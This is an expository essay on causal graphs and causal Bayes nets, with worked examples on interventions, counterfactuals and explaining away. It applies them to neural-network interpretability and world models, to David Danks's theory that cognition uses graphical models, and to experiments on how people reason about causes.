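# Causal graphs as models of minds and machines, and what they explain about AI behaviour

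## Causal graphs: the basics, and two claims made with them

A causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects. It consists of variables, things that can take different values (the temperature of a room, whether a light is on), and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. The idea goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines did the most to develop its modern mathematics. Epidemiologists and economists use causal graphs to work out what a drug or a policy would do, often from data that didn't come from experiments.

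Cognitive scientists have also taken up causal graphs, proposing that people store much of what they know as graphs of causes and effects. Machine-learning researchers use the same mathematics to study what a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, has learned and how it produces its output. Evidence for one kind of graph is not automatically evidence for the other, because the first is in a person's head and represents the world, while the second often represents the network itself.

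### Variables, arrows and rules

The worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Three equations cover the whole thing:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Each equation has one effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It contains less information than the equations. For example, it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that the two are multiplied. A causal model is a causal graph together with the rule for each variable.

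Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the modeller picked. If the flame is left out, the gas level becomes a direct cause of the cooking. Oxygen is not in the model, and the equations hold only while there is enough of it.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. If the knob is at 3, the igniter is on and the meat is over the flame, the meat comes out well done. Now suppose somebody forces the flame to low without changing the knob or igniter. To model this, we replace the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because changes travel only forward along the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* counts any suitably external causal process as an intervention, so no person has to be involved.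 In a randomised drug trial, the intervention is a coin flip, which replaces all the usual reasons why a patient takes a drug.

Few rules outside a kitchen are this exact. Where the rules are probabilities, the model is a causal Bayes net, and it has to satisfy the Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, near or remote. Once you know the height of the flame, the position of the knob has nothing more to tell you about the meat. It follows that the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor per variable:

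P(X1, X2, …, Xn) = P(X1 | direct causes of X1) × … × P(Xn | direct causes of Xn)

A causal graph can store the same probabilities in far fewer numbers than a full table. For ten yes-or-no variables, the table needs 1,023 numbers, but the graph needs at most 80 if no variable has more than three direct causes. This compactness is one reason to find causal graphs plausible as a format for memory, though it does not show that anybody's memory uses them.

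The Markov condition fails when the modeller omits a common cause of two variables, and it can fail when the variables are too coarse. For example, if one quantity drives two others and the modeller records it only as "high" or "low", the two effects will still carry information about each other even given that record. Anyone who summarises a brain or a large network in a handful of variables runs both risks.

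Observation alone also can't always determine which causal graph is correct. Suppose variables X and Z are related but become independent once you know a third variable, Y. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z both fit this pattern, and so does X ← Y → Z, where Y causes both. No amount of passive data can distinguish these three graphs, but experiments can. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence supports one answer or several equally well.

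### Seeing and doing

Cheryl, another of the encyclopedia's examples, sometimes runs short of potassium. The shortage makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines, but the bananas don't affect the migraines. She cannot tell when she is short of potassium, and she picks her breakfast without thinking about it.

She is short on 20 mornings out of every 100. When she is short, she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; otherwise each has probability 0.1. So she eats a banana on 18 of the 20 mornings when she is short and on 8 of the other 80. She is therefore short on most banana mornings, and gets a migraine on about 65% of them, compared with about 12% of mornings without a banana.

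Should she give up bananas? Write K for the shortage, B for the banana and M for the migraine. The factorised formula is

P(K, B, M) = P(K) × P(B | K) × P(M | K)

If Cheryl decides to eat a banana regardless of her potassium level, she intervenes on B, which Pearl writes as do(B = 1). The factor P(B | K) drops out because it described how her potassium level normally affects whether she eats a banana. The other two factors stay the same. The probability of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It is also 0.26 if she decides to skip the banana, so eating one has no effect on her chance of a migraine, even though seeing her eat one is normally strong evidence that a migraine is coming.

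### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In the example of Cheryl's breakfast, the probability of a migraine is different at each level. For association, it is 0.12 on mornings when she happens not to eat a banana. For intervention, it is 0.26 if she makes herself skip the banana.

A counterfactual is about a particular occasion. Today Cheryl ate a banana and got a migraine. Would she still have got the migraine if she had skipped the banana? To answer this, we use what happened to update our beliefs about today's background conditions, make the intervention in the model, and then compute the result. No arrow runs from the banana to the migraine, so whatever caused today's migraine would still have been there, and she would have got it with probability 1.

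Counterfactuals are usually harder to work out than this. Suppose that 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, against 6% of similar people who were not exposed. Ted was exposed and has cancer, and we want to know whether he would have avoided it without the exposure. Perhaps 6% of people get cancer whether or not they are exposed, and another 5% get it only if exposed. Then the probability that Ted would have avoided it is 5/11, or about 0.45. Or perhaps 11% get it only if exposed, a different 6% get it only if *not* exposed, and nobody would get it in both cases. Then Ted would certainly have avoided it. The second explanation is biologically odd, but even a perfect randomised trial could not rule it out, because both explanations predict the same cancer rates. The data therefore only narrow the probability to between 0.45 and 1. An American civil court needs to know whether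 it is above 0.5, and the data can't settle that.

### Two causes of one effect

A collider is a graph in which two independent causes share one effect. In an example from *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, the lights go out if a fuse blows or if there is a power cut. The blown fuse is C1, the power cut is C2 and the darkness is E, and each has the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

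The usual rule for combining the causes is the noisy-OR. In the notation of Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, it reads

P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1−b)(1−m1)^C1 (1−m2)^C2

The strength m1 is the probability that a blown fuse, acting alone, puts the lights out, and m2 is the same for the power cut. The leak b covers all causes the graph leaves out, such as a dead bulb. The lights stay on only if neither the leak nor any cause that is present puts them out, so the formula multiplies the probabilities that each fails to do so and subtracts the product from 1. An absent cause has exponent 0, so its factor is 1 and doesn't change the product.

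Let both strengths be 0.8 and the leak 0.1.

| Fuse blown (C1) | Power cut (C2) | Probability that the lights are out |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.82 |
| no | yes | 0.82 |
| yes | yes | 0.964 |

Let each cause also have a prior probability of 0.5. (This is a terrible estimate for fuses, but it gives the four rows equal weight and keeps the arithmetic short.) You come home and the lights are out. The probability that the fuse has blown is the share of the darkness that falls in the two rows with a blown fuse:

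(0.82 + 0.964) / (0.1 + 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.964) = 0.66

A neighbour then tells you there is a power cut. Only the two rows with a power cut remain, and the probability of a blown fuse falls to 0.964 / (0.82 + 0.964) = 0.54. If the neighbour had told you there was no power cut, the probability would have risen to 0.82 / (0.1 + 0.82) = 0.89.

The fall from 0.66 to 0.54 is called explaining away, which means lowering belief in one cause of an observed effect after learning that another cause was present. The probability stays above 0.5 because a power cut of strength 0.8 does not fully account for the darkness. A power cut of strength 1 would, and the probability would then return to 0.5. The rise stops at 0.89 because the leak leaves some chance that neither cause was at work.

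All of this depends on knowing that the lights are out. Before you look, learning of a power cut should leave the probability of a blown fuse at 0.5, because the graph makes the two causes independent. If the lights are *on*, that probability is 0.17, whatever you learn about the power supply. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, consider this last case especially useful for testing people, because learning about the power supply should change someone's answer if they think the causes boost each other's effect, but not if they apply the noisy-OR. They also warn that the noisy-OR isn't right everywhere, because it assumes that each cause acts regardless of the others, which isn't true of all causes.

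We can measure two things in a person's answers about a collider. The first is how much they explain away, which Dettki and colleagues calculate as the answer when the other cause is absent minus the answer when it is present, here 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35. The second is whether they commit a Markov violation, which means treating two variables as related when the graph makes them independent. In this example, a person would commit one by changing their answer of 0.5 after hearing of a power cut but before looking at the lights. People tend to explain away too little and to commit Markov violations.

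### A neural network as a causal model

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers that represent an input, such as a picture or a sentence. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The next layer does the same with the activations of the first, and so on up to the output, which in a language model is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. A network meets the definition of a causal model because its activations are variables, and the weights and the simple function determine how each variable depends on its direct causes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write networks in this form in *Causal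 Abstraction*, without probabilities, since the same input always produces the same activations.

One of their examples finds the larger of two positive numbers, X1 and X2, and is small enough to run by hand. Three units compute X1 − X2, X2 − X1 and X1 + X2, each with negative results replaced by zero, and the output is half the sum of the three. For inputs 5 and 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. If we intervene by setting the first unit to 0 and leave the rest alone, the output is 4, which is neither of the inputs. From this we learn how much the first unit affects the output for these inputs, just as we learned something about the meat by forcing the flame to low.

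Researchers can read and set every variable in a neural network exactly, as Geiger and colleagues stress. Nobody can do this as cleanly with a brain or an economy. Geiger and colleagues also point out that in one sense there is nothing left to discover, because the weights and activations already account for everything the network does. But a list of billions of multiplications doesn't help a person understand the network.

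Pearl's three levels apply inside a network just as they do to Cheryl. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in one layer predict refusal, that is an association. It doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, since something earlier could cause both. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is the effect of an intervention, under the conditions tested. If a particular prompt got past the model's defences, asking which change in activations would have made the model refuse it is asking a counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, often gather evidence at one level and state their conclusions at the next level up.

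### Two claims, and a weaker one

A person who holds a causal graph of the grill has a mental representation of the knob, the gas, the flame and the meat, and of which affects which, and uses it to predict and decide. In a book that Horst (2014) reviews in *Unifying the Mind*, the philosopher David Danks argues more broadly that many forms of human cognition use graphs of this general family. The corresponding claim about an AI system is that its activations contain a causal graph of whatever the system deals with. In both cases, the variables in the graph are things in the world.

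*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out conditions for saying that a network contains a world model. In one of its examples, a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the candidate world model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. For the network to contain this model, some simple function must recover the position from the activations. An equally simple function must not be able to recover it from the raw image, because then the network would have learned nothing. The position also must not be readable straight off the output, because then the task itself would have forced the network to represent it. Finally, the output must depend on the network's representation of the position. The paper illustrates this last condition with a network that Radford and colleagues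 trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote unfavourable text.

These are sensible conditions, but a network could meet all of them and still hold no causal graph. For example, it could represent a position on a floor plan, which contains no causal arrows. Li and colleagues deliberately cover only the present state of the world, not the results of actions, and they call a system that learns probabilistic causal models a very strong sense of "world model". So a researcher who finds a map inside a network has found part of what the claim requires. The network must also encode how changing one thing would change another.

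The claim that a causal graph describes how a system works is different, because here the variables are parts of the system. For a neural network, some versions of this claim are trivially true. The complete graph of all the activations describes the network perfectly. So does a graph with one arrow from input to output, and Geiger and colleagues note that any behaviour fits that form. The versions worth arguing about use graphs between these two extremes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal graph that explains the network's own graph and is much smaller. For the network that picks the larger number, one candidate has a single intermediate variable, whether X1 is at least as large as X2, and outputs X1 if it is and X2 if not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such a graph as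 a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network carries out. The hypothesis can be wrong even if the graph gets every output right. The test is causal abstraction, which requires matching interventions on the small graph and on the network to have matching effects.

Either claim can be true without the other. A small graph describes the network that picks the larger number, but that network doesn't store a graph of anything, since it only handles two numbers. Conversely, a network might store an accurate graph of the grill in a form so tangled that no small graph describes how the network works.

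Both claims go beyond the claim that a system behaves *as if* it used a causal graph. Dettki and colleagues fit the noisy-OR rule to the probability judgments that people and language models give about colliders. A close fit means that the answers are consistent with a single causal model, but it does not show how they were produced. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next position in noughts and crosses perfectly from a stored list of move sequences. It would be strange to credit that program with a model of the game. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models? (2025)* has a formal version of this point, in which all networks that make no errors on a task are indistinguishable by their performance on it.

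Behaviour can still be useful evidence. Suppose a program has memorised the three answers about the fuse, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.89. If the probability that a power cut puts the lights out is changed from 0.8 to 0.5, the right answers become 0.73, 0.62 and 0.89. Somebody who has the graph and its rules can change one number and work out the new answers, but the memorised list gets the first two wrong. A longer list could include the new answers, so getting them right does not prove that a graph is present. But the list would have to grow with every strength, leak and prior that a tester might vary, and at some point memorisation stops being a plausible explanation. Some other method of calculation could still get the same answers without a graph, and ruling that out requires looking inside the program.

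## The theory that people store knowledge as graphs

David Danks argues in *Unifying the Mind* (2014) that people hold graphs of this kind. He begins with an everyday example in which you notice that your dog is limping, conclude that her leg hurts, and decide not to take her for a walk. This takes some knowledge of dogs, an inference from an effect to its cause, and a decision, yet you move from one to the next without effort. You also ignore nearly everything else you know about her.

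His explanation is that beliefs about causes, concepts and decisions all draw on one store of graphs. Each kind of thinking is a different operation on that store, so one kind can use knowledge that another has added. A graph connects a variable only to those directly relevant to it, so following the lines from the dog's limp leads to its leg and not to the colour of its collar.

The graphs are graphical models, a family that includes causal Bayes nets. Each consists of a graph and some numbers, and a line between two variables means that one is directly relevant to the other. Some models use lines without arrowheads for features that merely tend to go together. Danks doesn't claim that all thought works this way. For example, he excludes the direct perception of causation, as when you see your hand push a door shut.

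### Concepts and decisions as graphs

On this theory, a concept is a graph whose nodes are the features of the things it applies to. Danks borrows an example from the psychologists Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett, who invented a species called the Lake Victoria shrimp. High levels of a neurotransmitter cause the shrimp to flee quickly, sleep in fast cycles and weigh more. To guess whether a particular shrimp is heavy, you work out the probability from the graph and whatever else you know about that shrimp. To decide what kind of animal something is, you compare how probable its features are under the graph for each kind, allowing for how common each kind is.

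Psychologists disagree about what concepts are, and Danks shows that several of the competing theories correspond to different graphs:

- If a concept is a typical member (a prototype), the graph has no lines at all. Given that something is a bird, its features are independent.
- If a concept is a set of remembered members (exemplars), one unobserved variable has an arrow to every feature.
- If a concept is a small causal theory, as with the shrimp, the arrows run between the features themselves.

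A prototype can also include pairings of features. For example, it can pair having wings with flying, because birds fly with their wings. Each pairing adds a plain line to the graph.

These translations are useful proofs, but they are weak evidence that people store knowledge as graphs. Danks says that his view inherits the experimental support for any theory he can translate. But then his view would gain support whether experiments favoured exemplar theories or prototype theories.

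A causal graph isn't enough for making decisions, because it doesn't represent what you want or what you can do. Danks uses a decision network, which has separate kinds of node for facts about the world, actions, values and the rule for choosing. In his example, you are deciding whether to turn on the light in a room with windows. An arrow runs from the time of day to the action, because you can see whether it is dark, and both the time of day and the action have arrows to the value. Suppose that being able to see is worth 10 and the electricity costs 1. At night, turning on the light is worth 9 and leaving it off is worth 0. By day, turning it on is still worth 9, but leaving it off is worth 10. If the rule is to choose the action with the highest value, you turn on the light only at night.

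A causal graph could also help people find options to consider. Danks proposes that people start from the outcome they want and consider acting on its direct causes. If none of those actions is good enough, they consider the causes of those causes, and so on. He and Stephen Fancsali simulated this on random graphs of up to 15 variables, with success worth 1. With the threshold for "good enough" set at 0.6, the method chose the best action about 80% of the time and lost less than 0.01 in value on average, but it checked about as many actions as an exhaustive search. Only with low thresholds did it do much less work (10–30% as much), and it then rarely found the best action but still chose reasonably well. Danks had not tested any of this on people.

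### One store or several

Even if graphs fit causal beliefs, concepts and decisions, people might store each separately. Danks points out that a weight on a spring and an alternating current obey the same equation without having anything deeper in common. So he needs evidence that all three use the same graphs, and he looks for it in cases where people learn something for one purpose and then have to use it for another.

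If each mental process has its own store of knowledge, little of what people learn in one task should carry over to another. If all processes constantly update one shared store, people should learn everything they can from the data, regardless of their task. Danks favours a shared store that only one process modifies at a time. On that view, knowledge carries over to other tasks, but what people learn depends on the task they learned it for.

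Danks's own experiment with William Nichols fits this reasonably well. People who learned about two treatments in order to choose between them could afterwards rank the treatments' strengths correctly, but their numerical estimates were skewed. Danks concedes that the instructions used causal language, which may have prompted people to track the strengths anyway.

### Learning a graph from data

There are three main ideas about how a learner could arrive at a graph, and they can be combined.

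One way to learn a causal graph is to test which variables are independent, an approach that Danks associates with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues. Suppose exposure to a virus is correlated with symptoms, but once you know whether someone is infected, knowing whether they were exposed doesn't help you predict their symptoms. The learner can then rule out a direct arrow between exposure and symptoms. Colliders are especially informative because they show which way the arrows point. If two variables are unrelated in general but become related once you know a third, both must have arrows pointing into the third.

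This method assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are never independent by coincidence. For example, exercise speeds up the metabolism, which lowers weight, but also increases appetite, which raises weight. If the two effects cancelled exactly, exercise and weight would be unrelated in the data, and the learner would wrongly conclude that exercise doesn't affect weight. The method also needs a lot of data if it relies on standard statistical tests, whereas people often learn from a handful of cases. Gopnik and colleagues therefore have the learner count each case as if it were several.

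Another idea is to score whole graphs with Bayes' rule:

P(graph | data) ∝ P(data | graph) × P(graph)

The learner starts with a probability for each graph, multiplies it by the probability of the data if that graph were correct, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This method works with small samples, but the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of graphs.

An example from Danks shows what such scoring can and can't do. In the 1980s many medical professionals believed that hearts fail because they have become too large. In fact the failure comes first and the heart enlarges as a result. Here are some invented figures for 100 patients:

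| | Heart enlarged | Heart of normal size |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failing | 16 | 4 |
| Heart not failing | 4 | 76 |

The correct graph, Failure → Size, fits these figures if 20% of hearts fail, 80% of failing hearts are enlarged, and 5% of the others are enlarged. The mistaken graph, Size → Failure, fits them equally well if 20% of hearts are enlarged, 80% of enlarged hearts fail, and 5% of the others fail. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each graph, both probabilities will still be 0.5 after a million such patients.

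Now suppose that a surgeon could take a patient at random and give them a heart of normal size without changing anything else. The correct graph loses its only arrow, so the probability of failure stays at 0.2. In the mistaken graph the arrow survives, and the probability of failure drops to 0.05. If the patient's heart is still failing after the operation, the probability of the correct graph becomes

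(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.8

A second patient with the same result would raise it to 0.94. The doctors had no such operation, and Danks notes that the backward graph worked perfectly well for predicting one condition from the other. He takes this as a sign that people learn only as much structure as their task requires.

The third idea is to use prior theories to limit the candidate graphs. Without loops, there are 25 possible causal graphs for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. But suppose you have two diseases and two symptoms, and you already know that the only possible arrows run from diseases to symptoms. Then there are only four possible arrows, which leaves 16 of the 543 graphs. Tom Griffiths and Josh Tenenbaum developed this into a general account in 2009, in which a background theory specifies what kinds of thing can cause what, and the learner uses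 Bayesian inference to compare the remaining graphs. The learner can acquire the background theory in the same way, from a more general one, and so on up to some basic assumptions about causality.

### What updating takes for granted

We still need to explain where those basic assumptions and the variables come from. A learner can't compare the two graphs of the heart without already having the ideas of heart size and causation. Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that Bayes' rule doesn't explain how a learner acquires the idea of causation, how she brings the relevant cases to mind and compares them in the right respect, or what makes her believe a conclusion rather than merely suppose it.

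The argument draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He thought that after we have often seen one kind of event followed by another, we feel our minds pass from the first to the second, and that this feeling gives us our idea of a necessary connection. A rule for revising probabilities involves no such feeling.

Defenders have several replies, and Wu discusses the best of them:

- Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum built a model that starts with a meaningless symbol and learns laws that give it the role of an intervention. So a system can learn at least part of what "cause" means, although the model starts with perceptual cues that its designers supply.
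- In hierarchical models, experience with some categories teaches the learner what to expect of new ones, so the starting probabilities need not be arbitrary.
- In sampling models, a few remembered cases stand in for the full list of possibilities, which goes some way towards explaining how relevant cases come to mind.

Wu accepts all of these as real progress but counts them as additions to Bayes' rule. A defender could agree without giving up much, since Danks, for one, is not committed to Bayesian learning. The demand for a felt experience is easier to resist because, as Wu acknowledges, someone who thinks a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning can reject it.

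The same paper gives a small example that is a bigger problem for claims about stored knowledge. Two systems each have to learn a hidden setting, which is either 0 or 1. Both update correctly and report the right probability when asked, but one uses the setting to classify new items, while the other always classifies as if the setting were 0. Danks's shared store requires that the causal graph a person reports also guides their choices, and correct reports alone would not show that it does.

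### In the head, or only in the description?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level the physical machinery. For a word processor, these are the editing of documents, the lines of code and the changing bits in memory.

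Many Bayesian models of thought are at the computational level, meaning that they describe what a rational person would conclude from the evidence, but not how people reach their conclusions. Researchers using these models find that people's conclusions come close to the rational ones. On this reading, a causal graph summarises the problem, and people need not store it in their heads.

Danks wants to do more than describe the problem people solve, and he thinks Marr's levels get in the way because they tie together three separate questions: which parts of a theory refer to something real, what the theory deliberately leaves out, and whether the behaviour is optimal. He holds that the graphs are real, has no firm view about the processes that use them, and isn't claiming that people are optimal. If the graphs are real, and your concept of a dog is one stored thing, then a mistake in it should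 show up both when you sort animals into dogs and other species and when you guess what an unfamiliar dog will do. A theory that describes only the problem gives no reason to expect matching mistakes.

Horst notices that Danks wavers on how real the graphs are. In one place Danks calls them "persistent objects in the mind", but elsewhere he requires only that people behave in systematic ways that operations on graphs explain best. Horst prefers the weaker version, in which having a model means being able to think in the ways the model describes, even if nothing in the mind is itself the model. This version is easier to defend, but it comes close to saying only that people behave as if they had graphs.

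A related argument holds that a model is defined by its content, not its format. A street map and a long list of directions can contain the same information about a town. Similarly, a causal graph of ten yes-or-no variables has the same content as a giant table that gives the probability of every outcome under every combination of interventions. On this view, someone who answers every causal question correctly has a causal model, whether or not they store it as a graph.

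That seems right, but the format matters to Danks because he wants to explain why thinking is easy. Each of the ten variables can be left alone, forced to "yes" or forced to "no", so the table needs 3^10 = 59,049 sections, each of them a full probability table, while a graph with few arrows still needs only a few dozen numbers. If one mechanism changes, only the part of the graph that describes it has to change, but much of the table may need rewriting. Two people who store the same content in different formats should therefore differ in how fast they answer, how they recover from a change and what errors they make.

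### Neural networks, ACT-R and Soar

Connectionism tries to explain thought with artificial neural networks. A network that recognises dogs usually represents "dog" with several units rather than one. If a layer has five units, their activations define a point in a five-dimensional space, and the concept corresponds to a region of that space. Connectionists often add that our thoughts appear structured because the network has learned to track the structure of the world, so explaining that appearance doesn't require graphs in the head.

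Danks replies that a graph could be spread across many units, provided that it stays stable from task to task. He also challenges connectionists to account for people's ability to predict, after only watching a system, what an intervention they have never seen would do. For example, someone who has learned that C causes E knows that forcing E to change won't affect C, even though they have always seen the two occur together. Danks wrote that no connectionist model made such predictions, but he called this an open problem, not an impossibility. He was writing in 2014, before large language models, so his survey can't show what neural networks can do now.

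ACT-R and Soar are cognitive architectures, general designs for a mind that researchers can run as programs. Both rely on if-then rules. In ACT-R, eight modules for things like vision, memory and goals communicate through a central one, which applies one rule at a time. In Soar, thinking is a search for a series of operations that leads from the current state to a goal. These designs explain the mind's unity by shared *processes*, while Danks explains it by shared *representations*, so in principle both accounts could be right.

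In practice, causal graphs fit badly into ACT-R. Its memory passes on one "chunk" at a time, such as the fact that Abraham Lincoln was the sixteenth president. A chunk holds a lot of information and is only loosely linked to other chunks, whereas a variable in a graph holds little and has many links. A large causal graph is too big to be one chunk, and splitting it up would lose the connections. Danks suggests that memory might hold the whole graph and send out only the part the current task needs, but nobody had built that version.

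### Objections from the data, and what mathematics can settle

Burr (2016), reviewing Danks's book for *Philosophical Psychology*, sometimes had to give him the benefit of the doubt that the graphs capture the experimental data. Markov violations are the clearest difficulty. For example, people who know a shrimp's neurotransmitter level still let its sleep cycle influence their judgement of its weight, even though the sleep cycle should add no further information.

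Danks has two replies. People may add causes that the experimenter left out, such as an underlying illness that affects both sleep and weight. Or they may doubt what the experimenter told them about the neurotransmitter, in which case the sleep cycle is further evidence. Burr says these replies do more than fit the data, because they connect the graphs to people's other knowledge. The replies are plausible, but an extra cause could be added to explain almost any violation after the fact. Testing the replies requires experiments that separately measure people's background beliefs or doubts.

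Burr also notes the lack of evidence from the brain. Danks attributes this to imaging methods that are too coarse to show how a representation is structured. An embodied account, which says that the brain mainly controls a body acting in its surroundings, might not need such graphs. But as Burr says, nobody has worked out that alternative in comparable detail.

Danks himself points out that the theory has trouble combining different kinds of knowledge. Total cholesterol is the sum of "bad" LDL and "good" HDL (ignoring a third component), which have opposite effects on heart disease. If someone sets the total to 100, the risk will be very different with 90 of LDL and 10 of HDL than with the reverse, so the graph makes no definite prediction. The arrows into the total stand for arithmetic and the arrows into heart disease stand for causation. Human knowledge is full of such mixtures, but there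 is no general method for reasoning with both kinds of arrow in one graph.

Before anyone runs an experiment, a theory like this can show that a modest store of numbers would be enough to answer a huge range of questions, and that a learner could in principle acquire it. It can also show which experiments would be a waste of time. For example, one theory of concepts uses graphs with plain lines, and another uses graphs with causal arrows. When one feature causes two others, a graph with plain lines can reproduce the same probabilities as a graph with arrows, so data on people's judgments of those probabilities can't distinguish the theories. It can't reproduce them for a collider, where two features cause one. Danks points out that Rehder's data from 2003 follow this pattern, with the two theories fitting people's answers equally well when one feature caused two others and the causal theory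 fitting better for colliders.

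## Experiments on how people reason about causes

Psychologists usually test this theory by teaching people a small causal graph, or letting them work one out, and then asking questions whose answers follow from the graph. People do well on many questions that depend on which way the arrows point. They also make the same two mistakes across experiments, Markov violations and weak explaining away.

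### Learning what causes what

In 2001 Alison Gopnik, David Sobel and colleagues tested children aged two to four with a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called "blickets", were on top of it. In one version, block A set off the box by itself, block B did nothing by itself, and the two together set it off twice. In another version, each block was always on the box alone, and A set it off three times out of three and B two times out of three. The music played two of the three times B was on the box in both versions, so a child who only kept track of that would judge B the same way in each. The children called B a blicket much more often in the second version.

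Sobel, Josh Tenenbaum and Gopnik followed this in 2004 with a harder problem. A and B together set off the box, and then A sets it off alone. Is B a blicket? Suppose that a fraction p of all blocks are blickets and that the box goes off whenever at least one blicket is on it. After the first demonstration, the probability that B is a blicket is

p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 / (2 − p)

The second demonstration shows that A is a blicket. That fully accounts for the first demonstration, so the probability that B is a blicket returns to p. The experimenters first showed some children that 2 of 12 blocks were blickets, and showed others that 10 of 12 were. The probability for B should therefore drop from 0.55 to 0.17 in the first group, but only from 0.86 to 0.83 in the second. Four-year-olds tended to say that B was not a blicket when blickets were rare, and that it was one when they were common. Simply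 linking blocks with music wouldn't produce this difference, because B wasn't on the box during the second demonstration.

Adults can also choose useful interventions. In 2003 Mark Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed people three aliens, some of whom could read the minds of others, and asked who was reading whom. All three aliens will often have the same thought if B reads A's mind and C reads B's, but also if B and C both read A's. Participants first watched the aliens' thoughts, then picked an alien and put a thought into its head. If you put a thought into B's head and C picks it up, C is reading B. People identified the right graph much more often after intervening than after only watching, and they tended to pick the alien they already suspected was the source of the others' thoughts.

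In 2005, Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer ran an experiment on the difference between seeing and doing, which Davis and Rehder describe in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*. People learned about an invented sleeping sickness in which a mosquito bite makes the body produce a substance called pixin. In one version, pixin raised histamine and, indirectly, another substance called sonin, but histamine had no effect on sonin. The other version reversed a single arrow, so that histamine affected sonin through two intermediate substances. Everyone then studied data on 20 patients and predicted a new patient's sonin level from the patient's histamine level. Some heard only that the histamine level was high or low, while others heard that a doctor had made it so with an injection.

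When histamine affected sonin, people used it to predict sonin whether or not the doctor had intervened. When the two shared a cause instead, people relied on histamine if they had observed it, but mostly ignored it if the doctor had set its level. They could do this without having seen any injections in the data, which is the ability Danks challenged connectionists to explain. But even when histamine had no effect on sonin, people wrongly thought sonin a little more likely to be high after an injection that raised histamine than after one that lowered it.

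### Forty-eight students and a collider

*Failures of explaining away and screening off* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2017) reports both the successes and the mistakes, and researchers have since reused its data to test models of reasoning. In the relevant part of the study, 48 undergraduates learned about a collider in economics, meteorology or sociology. Those given sociology might learn that high urbanisation causes high socio-economic mobility, because cities offer opportunities, and that low interest in religion also causes it, because greed then goes unrestrained. Others learned that high urbanisation causes *low* mobility, so that students' existing beliefs about cities would cancel out across the group. Neither the field nor the direction of the effect made a significant difference.

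After passing through a learning phase with a test, each student answered questions by moving a slider between 0 and 100. The slider started at 50, and a diagram of the graph stayed on the screen. There were 11 kinds of judgment:

| What the student judged | Judgments | What the graph implies | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect, given one or both causes | 3 | Higher with more causes present | As implied |
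| One cause, given only the other | 2 | No difference | Higher if the other was present |
| One cause, given that the effect occurred | 3 | Lower if the other was present | Lower, but only slightly |
| One cause, given that the effect did not occur | 3 | No explaining away (with the noisy-OR) | No explaining away |

Nobody told the students how common the causes were or how strongly they acted. This doesn't matter for the Markov violation in the second row, because the two causes are independent whatever the numbers are. But it makes it harder to show that the students explained away too little, since the right amount depends on the numbers.

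In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by finding the numbers that made the graph best fit each student's answers. They used a slightly different rule from the noisy-OR because it fitted better. The fit was good, with a correlation of about 0.77 and an average error of about 12 points out of 100. If we put the students' average fitted numbers into the graph, the probability of one cause is 0.78 when the other is absent and 0.60 when it is present, a difference of 0.18. Dettki and colleagues later put the difference in people's answers at about 0.1. So the students' explaining away was too weak even compared with a graph fitted to their own answers.

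The slider's starting position may partly explain this, because it could have kept answers near the middle. It can't explain the Markov violation, though, because two answers that should be equal would still be equal if both were pulled towards 50.

Rehder and Waldmann call the underlying bias "rich-get-richer" because the presence of one variable makes people expect the others. It also appears in chains and common causes, as in the earlier example of the shrimp's sleep cycle and weight.

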